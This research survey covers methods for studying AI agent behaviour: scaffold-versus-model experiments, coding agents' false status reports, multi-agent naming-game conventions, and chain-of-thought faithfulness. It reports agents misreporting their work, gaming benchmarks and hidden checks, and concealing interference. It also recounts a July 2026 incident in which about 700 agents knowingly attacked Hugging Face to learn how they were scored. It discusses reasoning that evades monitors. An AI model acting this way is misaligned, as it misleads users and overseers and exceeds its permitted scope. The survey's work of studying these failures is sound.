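*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which each agent received a small code repository and a one-line instruction. The repository contained a proper solution, a shortcut that looked finished, and a hidden check. Software recorded what the agent changed on disk, and Parikh compared that record with what the agent said. The 14 configurations were the products Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and eleven models in OpenCode. Each configuration ran six scenarios three times.

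In 12 runs, most configurations never took the shortcut and reported the job as done, but Codex and Gemini CLI each did so twice. The other six runs tested whether an agent would go along with a user who insisted on something the repository's documentation contradicted. Claude Code never went along without mentioning the contradiction, while Codex did so every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode.

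Parikh concludes that the scaffold is part of the behaviour. The Gemini comparison is weak evidence for that, because a gap at least this large would appear about 18% of the time if the scaffold made no difference. Small samples also limit the reassuring results, since an agent that never took the shortcut in 12 runs could still take it more than 20% of the time.

Experimenters can also change an agent's surroundings without changing the agent. Cherep and colleagues describe software that sits between a shopping agent and a website and alters what the agent sees, such as prices, ratings or prompts that nudge the buyer. Two versions of a page differ only in the altered feature, so a change in the agent's choice must come from that feature or from chance. The agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to every feature the researchers changed.

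That result is a reason to be careful with psychological tests designed for people. The same answer may mean different things in a person and in a model, and Rahwan and colleagues warn that machines may behave in ways quite unlike any animal or human. In another experiment, Parikh asked 45 models about harmless choices, such as what to name a cat, either neutrally or with a tag ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). Newer models tended to agree less often with the tagged question than with the neutral one. When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than with the neutral question. Researchers measuring a model's agreeableness could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which tag they used.

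Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring acts instead of traits. Yang and colleagues call a report "unfaithful" when the agent's records contradict or fail to support it, so they don't have to judge whether the model meant to deceive. When a behaviour needs interpretation, researchers can check whether people and software label it the same way. Parikh did this with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. The labels behind the main findings scored 0.80 to 0.87, except one for models that cite their own nature or rules, which scored 0.54.

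Another objection is that findings go out of date. Developers release new models every few months and sometimes change existing ones without notice, so a published rate may describe a system that no longer exists. Parikh proposes making tests cheap enough to repeat on every release, and the agent tests cost about two dollars per configuration. Repetition also reveals trends, which can still hold after a model is replaced. From older to newer GPT models, the effect of "right?" on agreement went from +4 to −28 points. In Claude models it went from +7 to −32, and two models that came out during the study fitted the trend. A reused test can end up in training data, so Parikh recommends adding new scenarios alongside the old ones. Studies of weights can also go out of date, since Cursor can replace its model several times a day.

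### Observing agents in real use

Experiments show what agents do in situations a researcher thought of. Tang and colleagues instead collected 20,574 real sessions with coding agents from 1,639 software repositories. Developers had published the logs themselves or agreed to public logging. GPT-5.4 searched each session for points where the developer objected to something the agent had done, and a second pass discarded almost half of the 29,896 candidates for lack of evidence. Two human experts judged 93% of a sample of the remaining cases genuine.

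In 23% of the 16,118 remaining disputes, the agent had misreported the status of its own work. In nine in ten disputes, the developer lost only effort or trust, but few disputes had a resolution in the log. In 91% of those that did, the agent corrected the problem only after the developer pushed back.

Tang and colleagues report that the share of disputes that were about false reports rose over time. This doesn't show that false reports became more common, because disputes per user message fell over the same period. The rise was also not statistically significant within either code editor sessions or command-line sessions. Part of it may reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, where 27% of disputes are about false reports, compared with 20% in editors.

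The method also misses every false report that the developer believed. Yang and colleagues addressed this by sampling reports whether or not anyone had objected. They drew 500 sessions at random from *SWE-chat* (2026), one of the two collections Tang and colleagues had used, and took at most one report from each. One researcher compared each of the 435 usable reports with the agent's records, and another verified the result. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim went beyond the records or contradicted them. Allowing for sampling error alone, the range is about 33% to 42%.

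Other researchers work only from logs and need no user in the session. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examines the runs of command-line coding agents step by step, including what they do after a decisive error. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares the agent's plan, final report and action log from each session after translating all three into the same six types of action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that some studies treat only a model's final output as its behaviour, while others include the intermediate steps. Researchers can detect false reports only by comparing the two.

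A finding in this field is typically a rate for a particular kind of system in particular conditions. The rates for false reports seem inconsistent because the studies counted different things.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Disputes over a false status report, among all disputes | 23% of 16,118 |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unsupported or false claim | 37% of 435 |
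| *Failure as a Process* | Failed runs in which the agent claimed success with fake evidence | 26% |
| Parikh | Runs in which the final message misstated or left out what the agent did | 5 of 18 for Gemini CLI, 2 of 18 for Claude Code, none for most others |

The figure from Yang and colleagues is high partly because one small mistake is enough for a report to count. In one sampled report, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll" when users had to press a button to load more.

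Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user objected. Only 6% misreported the outcome of a check, as in the Biome case, while 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent tested a plugin (an add-on program) with a stand-in for the real software, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. Another 8% credited work or results to the wrong thing. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the live service was still running the old version. The proportions may differ for errors that no user noticed.

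The study also serves as a small experiment on scaffolds. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that checks a report claim by claim for the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. When they just asked the same model whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, it caught 60% and raised more false alarms. The comparison doesn't show which part of the detector helped, and the detector may share some errors with the human labels it was tested against.

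### Causes and access

Logs often show that an agent went wrong without showing why. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause for 48% of the false reports. Critics of behavioural research can reasonably object that a pattern without a known mechanism may not hold in new conditions. For example, the 37% figure fits two explanations. Agents may overstate success because of a reward in training, in which case the habit should appear in other scaffolds, or because their scaffold cuts off long test results, in which case it should disappear when the scaffold changes.

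Cherep and colleagues agree that studies of a network's internals can support strong claims about causes, and they see these studies as complementary to behavioural tests. Behavioural tests can find a pattern, and interpretability researchers can then look for its mechanism. Experimenters can also test generalisation without knowing the mechanism, by changing the conditions and measuring again. In one robotics study that Cherep and colleagues cite, a simple controller that ignores its sensors matched trained networks on standard walking benchmarks. When the researchers added sensor noise, the trained networks got much worse, while the simple controller kept working.

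Knowing a mechanism doesn't guarantee generalisation either. Pan and colleagues found a refusal signal inside a model, but it was much weaker once the model's context included an agent's tool definitions. The objection is strong against conclusions drawn from logs alone and much weaker against experiments that vary the model and the scaffold separately.

Outsiders often can't vary the model and the scaffold separately, because companies keep many scaffolds secret. Rahwan and colleagues described this problem for social media and pricing algorithms, where the public can observe only inputs and outputs. Their answer is an audit, in which researchers send the same inputs to several platforms and compare the results. Parikh did much the same with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. An audit can show that one product misreports its work more often than another without anyone seeing the code, but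 it can't show whether the model or the scaffold is responsible. Researchers who set up false identities for an audit may violate a platform's terms of service, and Rahwan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether this could lead to penalties under laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Public logs avoid that risk but cover an unusual group of users. *SWE-chat* reports that its most common type of user meticulously corrects the agent's output, so disputes may be more frequent there than elsewhere. Sessions whose code the developer abandoned may have left no log. Claude models wrote 95% of the collection's responses for which the model is known, so the 37% figure is mostly about them. In *Multi-step SWE*, the two Claude models admitted gaps more often than the other models. If the same holds in ordinary use, the figure for other companies' agents could be higher.

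## Behaviour that appears only in groups of agents and in the field

Most experiments and logs in machine behaviour research cover one agent at a time. Rahwan and colleagues also wanted researchers to study groups of machines, and developers now run many agents that exchange messages. Earlier fits measured how a team's accuracy changes with its size, but groups can also develop habits and carry out joint projects.

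A *collective property* is a feature of a group that nobody can observe by testing its members one at a time. One example is whether a group settles on a single name for something, because a lone agent has nobody to agree with. Behaviour that nobody has tested for yet is not necessarily collective. Lynch and colleagues had to build an elaborate scenario before Gemini 3.1 Pro concealed its interference with an experiment, but they needed only one agent to observe this.

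A researcher can also show a single agent messages that other agents might have sent and record its responses. With enough of these tests, the researcher may be able to calculate what a group would do. The calculation also requires the group's size and the rules about who talks to whom, which can't be learned from testing one agent.

### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether agents can form conventions without a leader. Software repeatedly draws two agents at random from a group, and each picks a name from a list of letters. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt contains its last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt doesn't mention a group,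 and nothing rewards agreement beyond the pair.

The main experiments used 24 copies of one model and a list of ten letters. Several letters were about equally popular at first, and then one became dominant. Groups of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on a letter by the fifteenth round, while Llama 2 70B took longer. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing among 26 letters also agreed. Agreement is less reliable in other set-ups. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), where agents interacted on networks, only a minority of runs reached a single convention within 400 rounds.

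Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Unbiased agents should settle on each letter equally often, because all the letters are equally good names. The bias arose partly because agents had preferences from the start. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A, and their groups converged on A.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and tested the first choices of agents with no memory. None of the four models had a statistically detectable preference, yet their groups favoured one letter. For Llama 3.1, the researchers traced the bias to the early turns, where an agent chose M 50.8% of the time on its first turn, 48.7% on its second and 56.3% on its third.

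The third-turn difference came from how the model responded to particular histories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, went back to M 85% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history went back to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore appeared in more successful exchanges, and agents almost always repeated a name that had just succeeded.

The claim that the bias arises among unbiased agents needs qualifying. Llama 3.1 has no detectable preference between the two letters when its memory is empty, but it treats them differently after certain histories, which Flint Ashery and colleagues measured on one agent at a time. The test of first choices missed this bias because it covered only the empty memory. Single-agent tests can't show how often agents will reach each history, because that depends on what the other agents play.

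The researchers also tried to overturn conventions by starting groups in complete agreement on one letter and adding agents that always played the other. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched. The required share was larger when the group started on its favoured letter. Across models, it ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2, compared with 25% in an experiment with people. Llama 3.1 groups gave up the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

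These thresholds are rough. The Llama 3 groups had 48 agents, so 2% is a single agent. Those agents also remembered three interactions instead of five. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the threshold depends on both the model and the group size, and that in small groups it may vary substantially from run to run.

### Larger groups and networks

Calling a model for every turn becomes expensive with thousands of agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoided this by measuring a model's response to every memory an agent could have. With two words to choose from, each interaction has four possible outcomes, so the number of memories of up to five interactions is

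$$\sum_{h=0}^{5} 4^h = 1{,}365$$

Simulated agents drew their words from a table giving the probability of each word for each memory, and the results closely matched runs with the live model.

One study tested four models on eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen agents' initial preference, create one where there was none, or reverse it. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although the models' first choices were nearly the same. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

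Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. This threshold was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another, so a test with a few dozen agents can miss what a large group will do. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in cooperation games, where Gemini's strategies for managing a shared resource worked in small groups but failed catastrophically in large ones.

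In these naming games, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the earlier study's response tables to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks that limited who could interact. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. The next table shows how often groups choosing between "she" and "he" settled on "he".

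| Number of agents | Any agent can meet any other | Each agent has four fixed contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 100% |

The response table was the same in every cell, so the network alone reversed the outcome. No test of GPT-4o by itself could have shown which word would win.

The network also affected how large a committed minority had to be to overturn a convention. On a network in which a few agents have many contacts, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when the researchers placed them at random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. The simulated agents ran on models that are now old, and they played a two-word game with very short memories. The results show that contact patterns can matter, but give little idea of how much among agents doing ordinary work.

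### Groups of agents in the field

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It found many of the same statistical regularities as in human online communities. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents on the network for a month and reported that agents adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others.

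This is weak evidence for collective properties. Language models learn from human writing, much of it from online discussions, so the agents could produce familiar patterns without influencing one another. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* also acknowledges that it is unclear how many of the accounts had people behind them. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found so little sustained exchange that it suggests the activity may be mostly a thin imitation of human conversation.

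The July 2026 incident is better documented. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find information about how the test scored them.

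Agents on the board formed conventions, as in the naming game. One agent set up a personal mailbox, but no agent ever used it. About five hours later another agent introduced the same idea, apparently independently, and it spread. Agents also took on different roles. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. METR concluded that the group reached results that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

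The decision to join the attack may not be a collective property. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. In their recorded reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task but wanted to help their peers. An evaluator could have tested for this tendency by showing one agent the same messages and recording whether it joined. The division of labour and the joint results are collective, because they required many agents at once.

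The 90% figure also doesn't describe how the model behaves in general. Agents usually found the board after receiving an impossible task and looking for a way to cheat, so those on it were unusual. About 95% of them ran on the same internal research model. A message that persuades one copy of a model will often persuade others, so their choices were probably much less independent than those of 700 people would be.

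METR did not compare these agents with isolated agents given the same tasks, and it did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. An OpenAI researcher noted that agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they accepted one another's requests. METR relied on AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts and found these readers often unreliable. Its counts of messages and participants are more reliable than its account of why the agents in the transcripts acted as they did.

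### Prediction by simulation

The formula for the probability of one agent's run also covers a group, under the same assumptions, if the context on each call includes any messages the agent has read from other agents. Someone who knew $p_\theta$ for every context, all the scaffolds, the rules of communication and the environment's responses could therefore work out the probability of any group outcome, but the difficulty is getting $p_\theta$ on the contexts that matter.

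For simple agents this is feasible. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated 1,000 agents running a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a social network. Each agent sees a post, learns that $m$ of the $k$ accounts it follows have shared it, and decides whether to share it too. The researchers first measured the probability of a yes, $f(m,k)$, by asking the model 200 times for each pair of numbers. An agent decides again whenever another contact shares the post, so the probability that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have is

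$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{m'=1}^{m}\big(1 - f(m',k)\big)$$

For example, if the agent's chances of sharing are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 when one, two and three of its contacts have shared, it will have shared by the third with probability $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 0.50$.

Baumann and Starnini put these values into a mean-field theory, which tracks average proportions instead of individual agents. The theory predicted with good accuracy how far posts spread in the full simulations and how many initial sharers a post needed to reach most of the network. The predictions failed when the researchers averaged the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts. An agent with 2 sharing contacts out of 10 shared at most 1% of the time, while one with 20 out of 100 shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

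Small errors in the measurements matter most near the tipping point. Suppose each extra link that carries the post leads on average to $g$ further links that do. The theory then multiplies the effect of a small error along the network by

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

which is 10 when $g$ is 0.9 and 100 when $g$ is 0.99. A forecaster may know an agent's responses quite precisely and still be wrong about whether a post takes off.

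Once the measurements exist, this method can forecast behaviour in other networks without further calls to the model, provided the measurements cover the numbers of contacts agents have in those networks. But the measurements come from querying Mistral about two million times per post, not from its training data, architecture or internal workings. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared a post about gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. Weight-level science has no theory that would have predicted those percentages.

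Researchers can also fit laws directly to groups. *Physics of Agents* (2026) adapts the Ising model, a physics model of magnets, so that each agent updates its opinion under pressure from its neighbours. With the strength of this pressure fitted to agents' interactions, the model predicted behaviour on new questions and new kinds of network. But a good fit to the group doesn't show that the assumed rules for individuals are right. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), language-model agents reproduced how cooperation developed in groups of people, although the individual agents followed different rules from the people.

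All these methods become harder to apply when agents have long memories. Flint and colleagues needed 1,365 contexts to describe an agent completely, whereas many transcripts from the July incident ran to millions of tokens. A simulation would have to run the same model in a copy of the same environment, which would amount to repeating the event. Even METR could not query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

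A repeat would also produce only one more sample. Agents had started another message board about five hours before the main one, but used it much less. In another run, they might have favoured the earlier board, or a different agent might have become the coordinator. With enough repeats, OpenAI could have estimated how often a group forms and attacks an outside target. For much less money, it could have estimated how readily the model joins in once a group exists by showing single agents an invitation from their peers.

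## What this means for research on weights

Baumann and Starnini measured model responses thoroughly for sharing posts. Nobody can do that for every situation an agent might meet, so researchers have to choose where to put their effort. Some want to study training and weights first, while others would start with deployed systems. Another proposal is to build agents that do most of their work in text and code that people can read. Researchers could also vary both models and scaffolds in the same experiments.

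### Starting with the weights

A developer can rewrite a scaffold in an afternoon, and the new version will usually use the same weights. Findings about how those weights respond to a kind of context therefore apply to any scaffold that produces such contexts. When models differ widely in strength, the choice of model also accounts for most of the differences between agents' scores. Training in one setting can change behaviour in another. For example, training Claude Sonnet 4 on chats about ethical dilemmas cut its misconduct in agent tests to about 1%.

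*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, starts by pointing out that training examples fix a network's behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs. Infinitely many functions would fit those examples and differ elsewhere. Which one the network learns depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some functions rather than others, which comes from its architecture, the training algorithm, the order of the training data and similar choices. Agents often meet contexts unlike their training data, so inductive bias may determine much of what they do.

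UK AISI wants a theory that describes a training run, which adjusts billions of weights, using a few measurable quantities. No such theory exists yet, but with one, developers could forecast when a model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme and intervene before paying for the rest of the run. One candidate quantity is the local learning coefficient, which measures how complex the network's current solution is. The institute asks whether the coefficient's value during training predicts later changes in capability or honesty.

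The forum post *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* defends this kind of work against people who worry that present safety methods will suddenly fail as AI systems advance (the "sharp left turn"). Assuming more about future systems makes them easier to study, but it also makes it more likely that an assumption will be false. The post argues that assuming they will be "like the language models of 2023" is too specific, and that assuming they will be "agents of some kind" is too vague to have produced much progress. As a compromise, it assumes that they will be neural networks.

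According to one hypothesis, networks learn many separate skills, roughly in order of usefulness. If a small set of skills were enough for a large jump in general intelligence, a network would learn them early, so a sudden jump late in training would be unlikely. The post acknowledges that other researchers dispute such findings.

A commenter replied that the assumption might not last, because an aligned network could write a successor that works quite differently, such as a hand-coded search program. Agents already do a mild version of this when they write their own tools, as GPT-6 Astra did for a maze game. Also, even a complete theory of training would give only $p_\theta$, and a forecaster would need the contexts too.

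Under this approach, evaluation reports would include more detail about training. They would list the data and computation used at each stage, and give test results for copies of the weights saved during training, so readers could see when a behaviour appeared. They would also have to identify the exact version of the weights.

### Starting with deployed systems

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for looking beyond the model. Their main example is phishing. Suppose a marketing firm and a fraudster send a model the same request for an email that mentions an urgent deadline and tells the reader to open an attachment. The context $c$ is then the same for both, so each reply $y$ has the same probability $p_\theta(y \mid c)$. The malicious part is the fraudster's attachment,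 which the model never sees, so no change to the weights could make the model help the firm and refuse the fraudster.

Disinformation raises the same problem. An attacker can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading information on social media had 50 times as much effect on vaccine hesitancy as false information.

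They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output, for example in email scanners. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's whole history, which may contain hundreds of queries, while the model has to judge each query as it arrives. They want red teams, which try to misuse a system to find its weaknesses, to focus on early warning of what attackers can do. They also want outsiders to lead these teams, because a developer has little incentive to demonstrate a kind of misuse that it can't prevent.

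In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan extend the argument to government restrictions on releasing models. They call such restrictions brittle because they depend on one chokepoint, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They favour investing instead in society's ability to withstand attacks, for example by helping hospitals and schools find flaws in their own software.

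Kapoor and Narayanan have also helped develop methods for studying agents. Kapoor et al. (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used a language model to search agents' logs and found behaviour that scores alone would not have revealed. Some agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others had misused credit cards when booking flights. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors, one of which required a person to step in. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan also coauthored a paper that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy.

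The 2024 essay is mainly about misuse. It argues that its reasoning applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking, and it makes an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects to blanket claims that safety is or is not a property of the model, because some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) divides measures into controls on training data, changes to the weights and guardrails around the deployed system. It recommends combining them because each fails in its own way when used alone.

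The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a harder case for the essay's argument. No user was hiding a purpose from the agents, and many agents joined although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Stricter network limits might have stopped them, but their readiness to join depended on how the model responded to the messages it read. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes that limits on what a system can do are enough without alignment, meaning goals that match what people intend.

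Agents also weaken the premise that the model lacks context. If a fraudster has one agent write the email, build the fake login page and send everything, the whole scheme is in that agent's context. The fraudster can avoid this by splitting the work between sessions, so the premise still holds for careful attackers.

Training greatly reduced misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4, which counts against some researchers' claim that training can't make an agent's actions safe at all. These researchers argue that developers must instead limit each agent's permissions to what its task requires. The results also support limiting permissions, because an agent that misbehaves in 1% of such situations could still do serious damage if it encountered them often.

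An evaluation report in this tradition would describe a product, including its permissions, users and monitoring. It would also estimate *marginal risk*, the risk the product adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools.

### Moving work into text and code

An agent might pursue goals because the model is imitating a purposeful person from its training text, because training selected a network that pursues goals, or because a scaffold puts a goal in the prompt and feeds the model's plans back to it. Some AI safety writers argued in 2023 that developers should rely on scaffolds, because people can then read and edit the goal and follow each plan in plain language. A goal that training built into the weights would be much harder to find.

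Under the proposal, developers could fine-tune models to give honest, useful answers to narrow questions, but should not train them for success at long real-world tasks. They should also be wary of searching automatically for the scaffold that does best on a fixed set of tasks, because such a search might favour agents that pass themselves messages whose real purpose isn't stated.

Developers have since done both. Cursor rewards its model for the outcome of whole coding sessions, and *Darwin Gödel Machine* and *Meta-Harness* search for scaffolds that score well on benchmarks. The proposal's supporters had anticipated this pressure and suggested searching only among scaffolds that people can understand. The Darwin search gives them some encouragement, since the improvements it found were ordinary features that a programmer could understand.

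However, keeping a readable record can lower an agent's performance. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra at maximum effort scored 36 points lower when it had to rely on visible notes than when the scaffold preserved its private reasoning, though the two scaffolds also handled long histories differently. To get the higher score, a company would have had to accept a record that outsiders can't read.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

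Readable reasoning helps an overseer only if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call such reasoning *faithful* and test for it in several ways.

One test adds a hint to a question and selects the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found that the rate at which the written reasoning mentioned the hint was often below 20%. *Lie to Me* (2026) examines faithfulness in open-weight reasoning models, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines cases where such a model's reasoning and final answer differ. The percentages are hard to compare between studies because they depend on how the researchers decide whether a passage mentions the hint.

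Another test changes the reasoning itself. Let $q$ be the question, $r$ the model's reasoning and $r'$ a version that researchers have cut short or given a deliberate mistake. If

$$p_\theta(a \mid q, r) \approx p_\theta(a \mid q, r')$$

for the model's answer $a$, the answer did not depend much on the part they changed. Researchers can also look inside the network for an answer that the model has already settled on. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tries to decode and alter such early answers, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) investigates reasoning that has no effect on the result. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a model's real reasoning takes place in its internal states.

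Written reasoning can still be useful despite these results, because a model has to write out intermediate steps for some problems. In 2025, METR repeated the hint test with hints that were too complicated to use without working through them in writing, and the reasoning then almost always revealed them. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

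Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about long plans than about quick choices. An attack that takes hours needs planning, and METR learned a lot from the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But an agent can approve a risky command in a few tokens without writing down why. As models learn to do more without writing out intermediate steps, their written reasoning may reveal less.

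An agent's actions are easier to check than its reasons because the scaffold carries out each action and can record it. Yang and colleagues relied on this when they compared coding agents' reports with the agents' logs. An evaluation report that uses transcripts as evidence should state whether the evaluators read the model's full reasoning, a summary or only its actions.

### Varying models and scaffolds together

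Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Binding Constraint Thesis, want every agent score to come with a *Harness Card*, a form that describes the scaffold's execution limits, tools, context, agent loop, logging, checking and permissions. They also want researchers who compare models to either run them all in one disclosed scaffold or run every model in every scaffold. The second design needs at least two models and two scaffolds, with the same tasks, software environment and stopping rules throughout. The interaction effect in this design is the error of a forecast that adds a scaffold's bonus to a model's score. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands and Pi, that error was 24 tasks out of 63.

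Most interactions are smaller and take many more tasks to detect. An interaction is calculated from four noisy scores, so detecting one takes roughly twice as many tasks as detecting a difference of the same size between two scores. Liu and Han estimate that detecting a 5-point difference between scaffolds takes 445 tasks, so a 5-point interaction would take about 890 tasks, or 3,560 runs across all four conditions.

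Zhang and colleagues ask for a *recovery rate*, the probability that an agent gets back on course within $k$ steps of a detected error. Forecasters also need this rate to estimate success on long tasks.

Zhang and colleagues accept that users care about the complete product, and that separating the model from the scaffold makes little sense to a company deploying the product. They object only to reading product scores as a ranking of models. They leave open how to measure the difference between two scaffolds. No standard measure exists, so a company could make the scaffold look unimportant by testing two that are nearly the same.

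Under the combined approach, interpretability researchers could study models on the contexts that agents produce. Kapoor et al. have shared logs containing 2.5 billion tokens of model calls that could supply these contexts. This matters because, in Pan and colleagues' work on Llama 3.1 8B, a refusal direction computed from agent inputs detected harmful requests to an agent better than one computed from chat. UK AISI lists the related problem of finding out whether a model contains enough information to construct the contexts in which it would behave maliciously. A solution would help evaluators find dangerous situations that ordinary sessions almost never include.

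Researchers could also train one copy of a model in scaffold A and another in scaffold B, then test both copies in both scaffolds. If the copy trained in A reports its failures more honestly in both tests, its training has probably produced a disposition in the weights that persists when the scaffold changes. If each copy is honest only in the scaffold it trained in, the behaviour depends on the match between weights and scaffold.

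Parts of this experiment have been done. Tang and colleagues varied the hints and tools a model trained with, and Kutasov and colleagues varied the tools and system prompts in safety training, but neither study crossed several training scaffolds with several test scaffolds. Le and colleagues came closer and found almost no effect, but they used a weak model and recorded runs.

The main objection to doing everything at once is the expense. With three training scaffolds and five repeats of each, a laboratory would have to train 15 models before running any tests. That is practical for small models, but the results might not hold for large ones.

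### A rule that counts training computation

California's SB 53 is a current example of a law that defines its scope by the model. It covers developers of *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the law requires these developers to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control.

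A new scaffold does not add to the training operations that the law counts. If a model trained with $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations is given a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, the agent performs on the benchmark in question like a model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, but its developer stays below the threshold. Operations used for reinforcement learning inside a scaffold do count, so the law treats two ways of improving the same agent differently.

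People who put weights first can still defend the $10^{26}$ threshold. A developer knows a model's training compute before release and can't lower it by testing the model in a poor scaffold, as it could with a benchmark score. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers chose the number rather arbitrarily, and would have anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, monitor and report misuse. Another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute relays the counterargument that some outputs are harmful in themselves and that developers can prevent them most efficiently while building the model. The essay still finds many criticisms of model-based rules compelling. People who favour readable scaffolds would presumably want limits on training models for success at long tasks and rules about keeping agents' logs.

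The combined approach could keep the threshold to decide which developers must report, and require those developers to assess particular combinations of model and scaffold. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* gives a reason to assess the combinations. It notes that most existing frameworks focus on misalignment in the model. For agents that developers use internally, it defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to the company's code. Whether people can do those things depends largely on permissions and logs, which are part of the scaffold.

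Under such a rule, a developer that gave an agent new tools or wider permissions would have to repeat the assessment even if the weights stayed the same. The results could differ greatly, since OpenAI found in preliminary work that out-of-scope attacks could become more than 100 times rarer under a released product's scaffold and system prompt.
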